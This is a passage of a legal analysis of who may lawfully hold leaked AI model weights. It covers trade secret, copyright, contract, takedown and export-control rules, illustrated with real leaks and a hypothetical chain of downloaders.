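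NovelAI had not given the weights to researchers or customers. Its subscribers could use the model through the website but had no right to the file. The intruder and everyone who downloaded the torrent had unauthorised access. Downloading the LLaMA torrent was much the same, but that file had probably come from someone Meta had allowed to hold it.

In November 2022, NovelAI's parent company, Anlatan (2022), sent GitHub a takedown notice against one repository and 23 copies of it. Anlatan said that the repository linked to downloads of its leaked software and included some of its server code. It also said that the user had never been authorised to open the private original, and that this was the second time it had caught the same person distributing its model and code. GitHub gave the owners of at least some of the repositories a chance to make changes before it disabled anything. The torrent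 would still work even if GitHub removed all 24 repositories.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 20 October 2022, Runway, an American video software company, published version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face. Stability AI, a London company that had supplied the computing power for earlier versions, asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, julien-c wrote on behalf of Hugging Face that Stability had described the model as "a leak of their IP". Hugging Face did not know what the two companies had agreed, so it flagged the page as disputed but left it up while waiting for a formal legal request.

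Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied in the same thread that there had been "no breach of IP". He said that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion, and he thanked Stability for a "compute donation". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request without giving a reason in the thread.

The public record favours Runway. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, from August 2022, says that Esser and Rombach led the work. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the licence for the first versions as permissive and says it allows commercial use. The licence also lets people distribute modified versions. Version 1.5 was an earlier version that had been trained further, so Runway may have needed no permission beyond the licence everyone had.

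A British court later examined who had released the versions before 1.5. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability over the use of its pictures in training. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court had to decide whether Stability was responsible for the copies people downloaded from pages belonging to CompVis, Rombach's research group. She noted that the licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as the copyright owners. Emails and chat messages showed that Stability had collaborated on the model, but she found they did not establish that it had controlled the release.

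The judgment is only indirect evidence about version 1.5, because Smith called that version "unofficial" in passing and Getty had dropped it from the case. She was also deciding liability for the earlier versions, not ownership. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists an appeal as pending. Still, Stability's own announcement gave the leading role to other people, so it is hard to argue that paying for the computers made Stability the sole owner.

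Runway may have promised Stability privately that it would wait. One commenter on Hugging Face suggested this, but nobody produced an agreement. If there was one, Stability could have sued Runway for breaking it, but people who downloaded the model had made no such promise.

People who downloaded version 1.5 would be in a weaker position if Stability co-owned any copyright in the weights. In the United States, one co-owner can license a work to the public without asking the others. In Britain, all co-owners must consent, so Runway's licence alone would not have been enough. The licence on the earlier versions might not solve this, because it would not cover Stability's share of the new training. Stability's withdrawal makes such a claim unlikely, and on the public evidence the downloaders had authorised access.

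Another commenter in the thread went much further, arguing that nobody can steal a model built on Stable Diffusion because its licence is irrevocable and covers modified versions, so NovelAI's leaked weights belonged to everyone. This misreads the licence, which allows people to modify Stable Diffusion and publish the result but does not require them to publish it. The copyright permission comes from the original licensors and from people who submitted work to be included in their model. Because NovelAI had submitted nothing, it had not licensed its weights to the public.

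Researchers at Stanford later found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset that had helped to train version 1.5, which gave Stability a reason to distance itself from the model. A Stability spokesperson then told IEEE Spectrum that the company "did not release or maintain" that version. This does not quite contradict the 2022 complaint, since a company can own a model that somebody else released. But a developer may claim a model when it is valuable and disown it when it is embarrassing, so neither statement is very good evidence of who owned version 1.5.

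Runway eventually took down its page. Other people have put the model back online, including ZXC172, whose page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as an archival copy. Taking down the original page did not cancel the licence, so these copies are in much the same position as those of Microsoft's WizardLM-2.

### Later approval and long tolerance

A developer that discovers an unapproved copy can decide to allow it. Castle Freight's IT manager gave Brightwell's smaller model to an outside software firm in April, although Castle's contract forbade this. Suppose Brightwell finds out in May and tells the firm by letter that it may keep the model until the repairs are finished. The firm's access is authorised from then on. Brightwell could still complain about the April transfer, unless the letter also promised not to.

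If a person acts in a company's name without authority, the company can usually approve the act afterwards, and a court will then treat it as authorised from the start. Lawyers call this ratification. It would fit a case where an employee published a model on the company's official page without the required sign-off and the company then decided to stand by the release.

Ratification does not suit an anonymous leaker. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), an agent bought wheat for more than his principals had allowed. He intended to buy it partly for them, but did not tell the seller. They agreed to the purchase the next day and later refused to take the wheat. The House of Lords held that they were not bound, because a principal cannot ratify a deal that the agent never claimed to be making for it. Miqu Dev did not claim to be publishing for Mistral, so under this rule Mistral could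 not have ratified the upload and could only have granted a new licence.

A developer can also grant that licence to everyone by publicly releasing the same model. In July 2024 people shared what appeared to be the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a day before Meta released them. Someone who had downloaded the leaked copy could accept Meta's licence the next day and keep using the model with permission. Llama 2's licence did not cover the original LLaMA weights, because they were a different model.

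Silence is much weaker evidence of permission, because a developer may not know about the copy, may be unable to find the person who has it, or may think a lawsuit would cost too much and attract bad publicity. Paula Petrella renewed the copyright in her father's screenplay, then waited 18 years before suing over the film *Raging Bull*. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the US Supreme Court let her claim damages for infringements in the three years before she sued, the period American copyright law allows. She could no longer claim for earlier infringements, but her delay had not given the studio permission to keep selling the film.

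If copyright protects weights, the same would be true of LLaMA. Meta may well be too late to sue in the United States over a copy made in March 2023. But a person who copies the file today would be making a new unauthorised copy, and the years in which Meta sued nobody would not protect them.

Conduct can be stronger evidence of permission than silence. If Brightwell's engineers knew that the software firm had the model and spent the summer helping it fix errors, the firm could reasonably conclude that Brightwell had agreed. A court might find an implied licence, which is permission given through behaviour instead of words. It might also apply estoppel, which stops someone from enforcing a right if they led another person to believe they would not enforce it, and that person relied on the belief and would suffer if the right were now enforced.

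Mensch's edit to the Miqu page falls between silence and this kind of help. He ran the company, knew what had happened, and asked for credit when he could have asked for removal. Many open licences require little more than credit, so a user might have thought he was letting people keep the model if they named Mistral. But he had also just told the public that it was a leak, and his suggestion was brief and perhaps a joke. The comment about needing a licence shows that at least one user did not think he had granted one.

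If Mistral sued a hobbyist for running Miqu at home while the page stayed up with Mensch's comment on it, she would have a reasonable defence. That defence would be poor for a company that sold access to Miqu, because a request for credit is little evidence that Mistral permitted commercial use. Mistral could also end any informal permission by giving clear notice, since nobody had paid for it. Miqu is therefore still best described as grey.

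### Closed weights in 2025 and 2026

Limited searches of public reports found no confirmed leak of a leading developer's complete closed weights in 2025 or 2026, but they did find several incidents that are easy to mistake for one.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, a tool that runs on programmers' computers and sends requests to Claude. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* reports that a packaging error exposed 500,000 lines. The leak did not include Claude's weights, so someone with the code could study how the tool works but would still need access to Anthropic's service to get an answer from Claude. The "theft" in the title refers to distillation through networks of accounts, which did not involve the weights either.

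The OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) is a single entry covering both that leak and Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. The two events were separate, according to the entry's AI-written summary, but a reader who saw only the title could easily conclude that Mythos had leaked.

The Discord group that used Mythos without approval could send it requests, and the xAI key that KrebsOnSecurity described would have let strangers do the same with xAI's private models. Nobody has reported that weights leaked in either case.

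The closest case is at Fireworks AI, a hosting company that confirmed in November 2026 that intruders had accessed incomplete model weights. Part of a model may be useless without the rest. Fireworks AI also runs many models whose weights are already public, so the incident may not have involved a leading developer's closed model.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no closed weights have been stolen. The leaks of LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI's model became known because someone posted the weights for strangers to download. A spy agency or rival company that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never notice that a copy existed.

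## What law binds a later holder of leaked weights

Suppose Brightwell lends the weights of an unreleased model to a testing firm. Owen, an engineer there, signs Brightwell's confidentiality agreement and then copies the file for his friend Petra, who knows where it came from. Petra uploads it to Modelhall, a site where people share models. Ravi reads that evening that a Brightwell model has leaked, and downloads it to play with. Fourteen months later Hannah, who runs a translation business, downloads the same file from another Modelhall page. By then someone has renamed the model and attached an MIT licence, and nothing on the page mentions Brightwell.

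Petra, Ravi and Hannah all have grey access, because Brightwell gave Owen real permission that he had no power to extend to others. The legal positions of the four differ widely. Hannah may owe Brightwell nothing, while Owen could go to prison. Computer access law hardly matters to Petra, Ravi and Hannah, since none of them accessed a computer belonging to Brightwell or the testing firm.

### What each person knew

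Trade secret law suits weights well. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers technical information of any kind, however its owner stores it and whether a person or a machine produced it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot easily get it by proper means. Brightwell took reasonable measures if it gave the weights only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement.

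Under the statute, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. A person also misappropriates a secret by using or disclosing it without consent if they had reason to know, at that time, that it came through someone who used improper means or who owed the owner a duty to protect it.

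Owen broke his duty, and Petra knew it. Ravi had read that the model leaked, which is enough even if he has never heard of Owen. Hannah's case is harder because it depends on what she had reason to know.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has much the same effect. Under Article 4, a later holder acts unlawfully if they knew or ought to have known that the secret came, directly or indirectly, from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. Brightwell can therefore pursue a holder who got the file through several strangers, because the rule covers indirect receipt. WIPO's *Overview of National and Regional Trade Secret Systems* notes that member states may protect secrets more strongly than the directive requires, so the details vary between countries.

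A renamed model with an ordinary licence gives Hannah little reason for suspicion. She would have more if the page named no developer, or if a commenter had called the model stolen, as one did on the Miqu page. A court may also expect more of a business than of a hobbyist. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley advises companies to check the origin and licensing history of any weights they get through an intermediary. If most companies start doing that, Hannah will find it harder to say that she had no reason to check.

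Under both laws, whether a use of the secret is lawful depends on what the person knew at the time. Brightwell can therefore change Hannah's position by writing to her. If the model is still a secret and the letter arrives on Tuesday, her use on Monday may be lawful and the same use on Wednesday unlawful. But under Article 13 of the directive, a court can let someone who started in good faith pay compensation instead of stopping, if a ban would do them disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. The compensation cannot exceed what a licence would have cost.

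American law has a narrower rule for secrets that someone learns by accident or mistake. The person is liable for using or disclosing the secret only if they had reason to know about the mistake before they materially changed their position. The rule is a poor fit for a deliberate leak, but it could help Hannah if Brightwell had accidentally published the weights itself and she had built her product around them before she learned of the error.

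Hannah's customers face less legal risk than she does. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), Intel had run a program that another firm had written using a software company's secrets. Intel had only the finished program and never saw the source code that contained the secrets. A California appeals court reasoned that running the program did not use the secrets, just as eating a pie does not use the recipe. Someone who types a sentence into Hannah's translation website is in Intel's position, but Hannah has the whole file of weights, and the weights themselves are the secret.

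Owen could also be prosecuted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), theft of trade secrets is a federal crime if the thief knows that it will injure the owner to someone else's benefit. The statute requires an intended economic benefit, so an engineer who leaked a model purely as a prank could argue that it doesn't apply to him, but his argument would be weak if he knew that companies would download the model and use it for free. A separate and more serious offence covers theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

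### When publication ends the secret

Information stops being a trade secret once it is generally known, even if someone stole it first. American courts first worked out how this applies to the internet in lawsuits brought by the Religious Technology Center, which controls the Church of Scientology's scriptures.

Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted some of the church's confidential texts to an online discussion group. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), Judge Ronald Whyte held that Erlich could not use his own postings to argue that the texts were no longer secret. But other people had posted some of the same material, and Whyte thought this prevented the church from enforcing its trade secret rights in it, even though those people had probably obtained it improperly. He was troubled that one anonymous person could destroy a valuable secret this way.

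Judge Leonie Brinkema went further the same year in *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma*, a case about church documents that had been in an open court file for 28 months and on the internet for ten days. She wrote that someone who merely downloads a secret is not liable, though the person who first posted it may be. On that view, Ravi would not be liable even though he knew about the leak. That is hard to reconcile with the current federal statute, which covers anyone who acquires a secret with reason to know it was improperly obtained. Congress extended the statute to private lawsuits in 2016.

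The DVD industry's case against Andrew Bunner is a closer match for leaked weights, because it concerned a file that people wanted to run. Film companies scrambled their DVDs with a system called CSS and gave the keys only to manufacturers who promised secrecy. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian, posted DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the discs. Programmers copied it, and people printed the code on T-shirts. The industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 sites complied. By the end of December they had counted at least 118 web pages that carried or linked to the program, across 11 American states and 11 countries.

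The trial judge ordered Bunner and many other defendants to stop publishing DeCSS, which Bunner had put on his own website. The judge reasoned that if posting a secret online ended its protection, thieves would post what they had stolen as quickly and widely as possible. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that such an order did not violate free speech if trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether it did.

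In *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found that the industry could not show that any secret remained when Bunner posted his copy of DeCSS. The court wrote that publication on an obscure page, or for a short time, need not end a secret, but people had republished DeCSS so fast that it soon became available to anyone who wanted it. The industry argued that Bunner should still be liable because he knew the program's origins. The court replied that almost everybody knows the origins in a well-publicised case, so the whole public would be liable for passing the information on. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), the industry had dropped its case against Bunner the month before the ruling.

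Hannah is therefore probably safe under American trade secret law, whether or not she knew about the leak, because the file had already been copied for fourteen months. Ravi's case depends on how far the file had spread by the evening he downloaded it. Nobody could say when Bunner posted DeCSS, but Modelhall's logs would show the minute of Ravi's download. If he was the fortieth person to take the file, Brightwell could plausibly argue that its competitors did not yet have it. Brightwell would probably have a weaker claim over his use of the model a year later, though a court could still take away any head start he had gained.

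Brightwell has one good reply, which is that the model may still be valuable to it after the leak. The Court of Appeal said the concern is whether the information keeps its value to the owner despite publication. A bank or a large technology company may refuse to run leaked weights for fear of a lawsuit, so Brightwell can still sell it the model. But this argument is partly circular, because the fear of a lawsuit depends on the secret still being protected. The leak would also leave some of Brightwell's other secrets intact, such as its training methods, which nobody can simply read off the weights.

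Owen and Petra gain much less from the publicity. Brightwell can claim damages from them for destroying the secret. The directive contains an idea similar to Judge Whyte's. A defendant can ask a European court to lift an order once the information is no longer secret, unless the defendant was responsible for the loss of secrecy.

### Whether copyright protects weights

Whyte did order Erlich to stop copying the church's texts, but on copyright grounds, because publishing a work does not end its copyright. Copyright would therefore be useful to a developer whose weights are no longer secret, but no court appears to have decided whether it covers weights. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, an online guide for researchers, calls the question open and says many organisations take the calculated risk of assuming it does.

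Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, make the fullest case against copyright protection for model weights in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They start from the American rule that only a human can be an author. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a client who describes a picture to an artist, who then decides what it looks like. Henderson and Lemley say a developer is in much the same position, because its staff choose the data and the training method but an automatic process sets the model's billions of numbers.

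Their other main argument is that copyright does not cover a process or method of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Copyright in a recipe book, for example, does not cover the method of baking a cake.

A developer can answer that courts already protect files that no human can read. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court held that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote line by line, and no such text exists for weights. That difference is real, but copyright can also protect photographs, even though a camera fixes the image automatically. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde and arranged the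 costume, background and light.

Developers make choices too when they filter the training data, commission example answers, decide how the model should behave, and pick one version from many. But Sarony could see what his photograph would look like, and his choices are visible in it, while nobody can point to the part of a weights file that shows a developer's taste. I think Henderson and Lemley have the better argument about the long first stage of training, which mostly uses text that automated tools gathered from the internet. The question is closer for a small model that a few people trained on material they wrote and arranged themselves.

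Official statements since then have not settled the question. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be the sole author of a picture, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. Stephen Thaler had told the Copyright Office that his software made the picture by itself. A developer applying to register weights, by contrast, would name its employees as authors, so a court would have to decide how much they had contributed. The Copyright Office repeated in January 2025 that prompts alone do not normally make someone an author, but it was discussing model outputs, not weights.

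British law gives developers another route to copyright. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, when a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, the author is whoever made the necessary arrangements, which describes a developer well. But the work must still be original. Courts normally judge originality by the author's creative choices, and it is unclear how a work with no human author could pass that test. The British government consulted in December 2024 on whether to abolish the rule on computer-generated works.

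The EU has a separate database right, which protects investment rather than creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could qualify as a database because they are a collection of numbers that a person can retrieve individually. The same would be true of fine-tuned weights.

The argument that the EU's database right protects weights has two serious problems. First, the contents of a database must be independent of each other. The EU's Court of Justice takes this to mean that an item keeps its informative value when someone takes it out of the collection, as a train time does. A single weight has no informative value on its own. Second, the court held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that only money spent on finding and checking existing data counts, not money spent on creating it. Training creates the weights, so money spent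 on it would not count. Even if a developer overcame both problems, the right belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so Mistral could claim it but an American company could not.

Nobody yet knows whether copyright protects Brightwell's weights. If it does, it would be much stricter on Hannah than trade secret law is, because copyright infringement does not depend on knowledge. She copied the file when she downloaded it, and under *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993) she probably makes another copy each time she loads it into memory. Her good faith might reduce the damages, but it would not be a defence.

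If Brightwell is American, it would have to apply to register the weights with the Copyright Office before suing. If the Office refused, Brightwell could still sue, but it would have to notify the Office, which could then join the case to argue that the weights have no copyright. Brightwell would have a simpler claim if the leaked download included its own software for running the model, because programmers wrote that software. But Henderson and Lemley point out that users can usually run weights with other software, so Ravi could delete Brightwell's program and keep the model.

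### The hosting site and the takedown notice

Brightwell will probably start by sending Modelhall a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The notice must identify a copyrighted work and the file that infringes it, and state the sender's good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has permitted the use. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only that it is entitled to act for the owner of the right it claims.

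The notice is therefore only an allegation that copyright exists. Brightwell can honestly send one while the law is unsettled, because a reasonable lawyer could believe that weights qualify for copyright. But a sender who knowingly misrepresents that a file infringes can owe damages, so Brightwell would risk liability if its own lawyers had already concluded that it had no copyright.

Modelhall does not have to judge the argument. If it removes the file promptly, the Act protects it from copyright damages over what its users upload. If it leaves the file up, it could lose that protection and would earn very little by doing so, which means a doubtful claim can be as effective as a good one in getting a file removed.

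If Petra, the uploader, sends a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake, Modelhall can put the file back after ten working days unless Brightwell sues her. But she would have to give her name and address and agree that a court has jurisdiction over her. Someone who has just published a stolen model is unlikely to do that. A person who has only posted a tool for downloading the file has less to fear from sending a counter-notice. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta stopped sending notices about LLaMA as copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. If Meta had continued, it would eventually have had to ask a court whether copyright protected its weights at all.

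The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* may reduce the pressure on hosts. The case concerned an internet provider whose customers pirated music, and the decision narrowed when a company is liable for other people's infringement. Copyhype (2026) reports that lawyers expect copyright owners to respond by accusing platforms of infringing directly. Modelhall is more exposed to that accusation than a company that only carries traffic, because it stores the file.

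American law has no such notice system for trade secrets, and a host may be immune from trade secret claims anyway. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post. It makes an exception for intellectual property law, but when Congress let companies sue over trade secrets in 2016, it specified that the new law does not count as intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes. A federal court in Massachusetts relied on this in 2018 to dismiss a trade secret claim against Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. If other courts agree, Brightwell could not use its strongest claim, trade secrets, against Modelhall and would have to rely on a copyright that may not exist.

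Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for a user's file until it knows that the file is illegal, and then it must act quickly. This rule covers every kind of illegal content, so anyone notifying a European host can say plainly that the file is a stolen trade secret.

### Licences and strangers

Owen signed a confidentiality agreement, so Brightwell can sue him for breaking it. Nobody else in the story has agreed to anything with Brightwell. Henderson and Lemley explain that a contract binds only the people who made it, unlike copyright and other intellectual property rights, which apply to everyone.

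Open-source licences bind people who never met the author, but they do so through copyright. Copying a protected program is unlawful without the owner's permission, and the licence gives that permission on certain conditions. Anyone who ignores the conditions loses the permission and infringes the copyright. If weights have no copyright, people need no permission to copy them, so Brightwell's conditions would bind only those who had clicked to accept them.

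Even those people might escape some of the terms. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, and American courts disagree about whether this applies to contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, although the listings had no copyright. In 2022, another rejected a claim that Google had broken the terms of Genius, a website that forbade copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. The court held that Genius, which did not own the lyrics, could not use a contract claim to create something like a copyright of its own.

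Henderson and Lemley think that bans on building competing models are the AI terms most likely to fail in this way. This is little comfort to Owen, because his agreement protects a secret rather than controlling copies of something already public. In 2024, a California judge who rejected a similar claim by X, the social media company, also said that he was not concerned with contracts that sophisticated parties had negotiated.

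Petra never accepted Brightwell's agreement, but she may be liable if she persuaded Owen to break it. Encouraging someone to breach a contract can be a wrong in itself, and inducing a breach of secrecy is one of the improper means listed in the trade secret statute. If Owen simply offered her the file, the claim against her is much weaker.

Hannah's MIT licence gives her little protection. Whoever attached it had no rights in the model and so could not license it to her. The licence helps her show that she acted in good faith, which matters under trade secret law. It would not excuse her under copyright law, though she did not need a licence if weights turn out not to be protected by copyright.

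### Fine-tunes, merges and difference files

People usually modify leaked models. Suppose Ravi fine-tunes Brightwell's model on medical questions and publishes the result as his own. Each weight in his version equals Brightwell's weight plus a small change, so his file still contains most of what Brightwell paid to develop. If the original was secret at the time, he has used the secret as well as acquired it. If copyright protects weights, he has probably both copied and adapted the original.

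Someone who uses Ravi's model is in a position like Hannah's, despite the work Ravi put into it. The directive also makes it unlawful to sell goods that significantly benefit from a stolen secret if the seller ought to have known the secret was stolen, though it is uncertain whether a downloadable file counts as goods. Ravi may also be unable to stop others from copying his version, because American copyright law does not protect the parts of a new work that use someone else's material unlawfully.

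In 2023, the university team behind Vicuna, a chatbot adapted from LLaMA, avoided passing on Meta's weights by publishing a file of the differences between each Vicuna weight and the corresponding LLaMA weight. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Vicuna, the file recorded 0.03. A researcher with Meta's permission could add the differences to LLaMA's weights and run Vicuna, but the file was useless to anyone without LLaMA. The team said it did this to comply with LLaMA's licence.

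By then anyone could get LLaMA from the torrent, so the method did little to stop unapproved people from using Vicuna. Other people soon uploaded the finished weights. The method did give the team a good answer to Meta, since the team had not given anyone a copy of LLaMA. Adding the differences to a leaked copy did not fix a person's defective permission to use LLaMA.

If weights have copyright, distributing a difference file might still infringe it. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), a company sold extra levels that players had made for the game Duke Nukem 3D. The files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions about which pictures to show and where. The Ninth Circuit still held that they infringed, because they were new stories about Duke Nukem, which only the game's owner had the right to create. Vicuna's differences were likewise useful only with LLaMA, but they contained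 no story or character. The court relied heavily on those elements, so the comparison probably favours the researchers.

Merging combines two or more models without further training. The simplest method averages their weights. If a weight is 0.80 in the leaked model and 0.40 in an openly licensed model, it is 0.60 in the merged model. The merged weights may all differ from those in both originals, even though each is calculated from both. The test in American copyright law is whether the new work is substantially similar to protected parts of the old one, and nobody knows how a court would apply that to an average of two lists of numbers. After several rounds of merging, the leaked model's share may be a sixteenth or less.

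The stacked model that someone made from Miqu is easier to judge because it contains whole blocks of the leaked weights, which is copying whatever the creator calls it. Brightwell could prove the copying by comparing the two files layer by layer. A merge of this kind has the same legal defect as the original, and an open licence on one part does not cover the rest.

A contract covering the original weights does not carry over to fine-tunes and merges made from them. A trade secret claim can extend to these models for as long as the secret lasts, but after wide publication a developer would need copyright to stop people from using them.

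### Models that contain other people's songs

In two cases brought by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, German courts have ruled that a model can itself be an infringing copy. The copyright in both cases belonged to the songwriters, and the courts did not decide whether model weights have copyright of their own.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026), the court held that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics, because prompts made it reproduce them. The Decoder contrasts this with the English High Court's ruling in the Getty Images case that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two rulings are partly compatible, because the English judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures,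 whereas the German court found that OpenAI's model did contain the lyrics.

The same Munich court ruled against Suno, a music generator, on 31 July 2026. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* explains that GEMA's testers gave Suno the lyrics, titles and styles of six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but none of the melodies. They generated between 4 and 176 outputs for each work and submitted one. Suno produced recognisable versions of the tunes, so the court inferred that two versions of its model retained the music. It held that the model files on German servers were unlawful copies, but also said that not every model memorises its training data. The ruling was not yet final when that account appeared.

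These rulings create a risk for Hannah that is separate from whether Brightwell permitted her to use its model. If the model can recite protected lyrics and she stores it in Munich, GEMA could complain even if Brightwell had given her written permission. GEMA has no complaint if the model has memorised nothing, but Brightwell's complaint is unchanged.

The rulings do suggest an odd way for a developer to get copyright protection. Henderson and Lemley imagine a company training its model to memorise a text it owns, then arguing that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. The argument might now work in Munich, but Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to make it in court, because authors use the same argument when they sue AI companies.

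### The five people compared

The table assumes that Brightwell took proper care of its secret, and that Modelhall and its users have no other dealings with Brightwell.

| Person | Trade secret law | Copyright, if weights have any | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owen, who leaked the file | Liable, and perhaps guilty of a crime | Liable for copying | Liable for breaking his agreement |
| Petra, who first uploaded it | Liable, because she knew its origin | Liable for copying and distributing | Not bound, but perhaps liable for persuading Owen |
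| Modelhall, which hosts it | Perhaps immune in the United States; in the EU, safe until it knows | Protected from damages in the United States if it removes the file promptly after notice | Not bound |
| Ravi, who downloaded early and knew | Liable if the model was still secret that evening | Liable | Not bound |
| Hannah, who downloaded late and did not know | Probably not liable | Liable despite her good faith | Not bound, and her MIT licence is worthless |

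## Government permission as a second requirement

A transfer approved by the developer may still need an export licence. Anthropic wanted foreigners to have access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreigner, including those on its own staff, could use either model.

An export licence does not replace the developer's permission either. If a thief took weights from Brightwell and obtained a licence to send them to Brazil, the weights would still be stolen even though the export was lawful.

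### Four kinds of transfer

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. They apply to four kinds of transfer.

| Term | What happens | Example with Brightwell's smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export | An item leaves the United States | Brightwell sends the weights from Seattle to Castle Freight's office in Leeds |
| Re-export | An item goes from one foreign country to another | Castle copies the weights from Leeds to a depot in Dubai |
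| In-country transfer | An item changes its user or its use within one foreign country | Castle gives the weights to an arms manufacturer in Leeds |
| Deemed export | Technology or source code reaches a foreign person inside the United States | Brightwell gives the weights to a Brazilian engineer in Seattle |

The regulations still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Castle may need the US government's permission to copy a file from Leeds to Dubai, even if no American takes part. An in-country transfer can happen without the file moving. If Castle stopped using the model to plan deliveries and started using it to plan air strikes, the new use could count as a transfer.

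Permanent residents of the United States and people with asylum there are not foreign persons under these rules. For a foreign person, a deemed export counts as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Brightwell might therefore need a licence to show a Chinese engineer something that it could show a British engineer without one.

A deemed export has to involve technology or source code. Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, does not count. Weights fit none of these categories well. They resemble object code because nobody can read them, but BIS classed them as technology when it first controlled them.

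Most exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are classed as EAR99, and companies can send them to most buyers in most countries without a licence.

### Classification 4E091

The list had an entry for model weights for 22 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the entry in January 2025 with the code 4E091, in which 4 stands for computers and E for technology. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), the framework's goal was to keep advanced models away from malicious actors while giving responsible foreign buyers access to them.

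The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of that speed would take almost ten months to reach the threshold.

The threshold was based on the computing used in training, not on what a model could do. Brightwell could have distilled its largest model into a much smaller one and sent that abroad without needing a licence under this entry, even if the smaller model performed nearly as well at a dangerous task.

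The rule exempted published weights. The Paypers' *BIS issues interim final rule* (2025) describes the control as a global licence requirement for certain unpublished weights, and the White House said at the time that the rule did not stop developers from publishing open models. Brightwell would therefore have needed permission to send a large closed model to one customer in Brazil, but could have published the same weights online without it. BIS accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at that point.

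The framework also covered some models trained outside the United States, through a new "foreign direct product" rule for weights. Such rules give BIS authority over certain products made abroad with American technology. A Japanese developer that trained a large closed model on American chips could have needed BIS's permission to export it, even if neither the company nor the model had ever been in the United States.

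In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster attributes the change partly to protests from industry and American allies. The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it along with the foreign direct product rule for weights. A company that exported covered weights during those 18 months formally broke a rule, but BIS could hardly have punished it after that announcement.

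With 4E091 gone, no entry on the American list covers AI weights as such. Closed weights probably belong in EAR99, if they count as technology or software at all. Brightwell could usually send them to a customer in Brazil without a licence. It would need one to send them to Iran, to most companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List, or to anyone it knew would use them for Chinese military intelligence. Treasury sanctions could separately forbid some of the same transfers.

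BIS can also restrict a model by sending its developer an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that they often precede a public rule. The letter to Anthropic used the same method to impose a much broader restriction.

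### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letters

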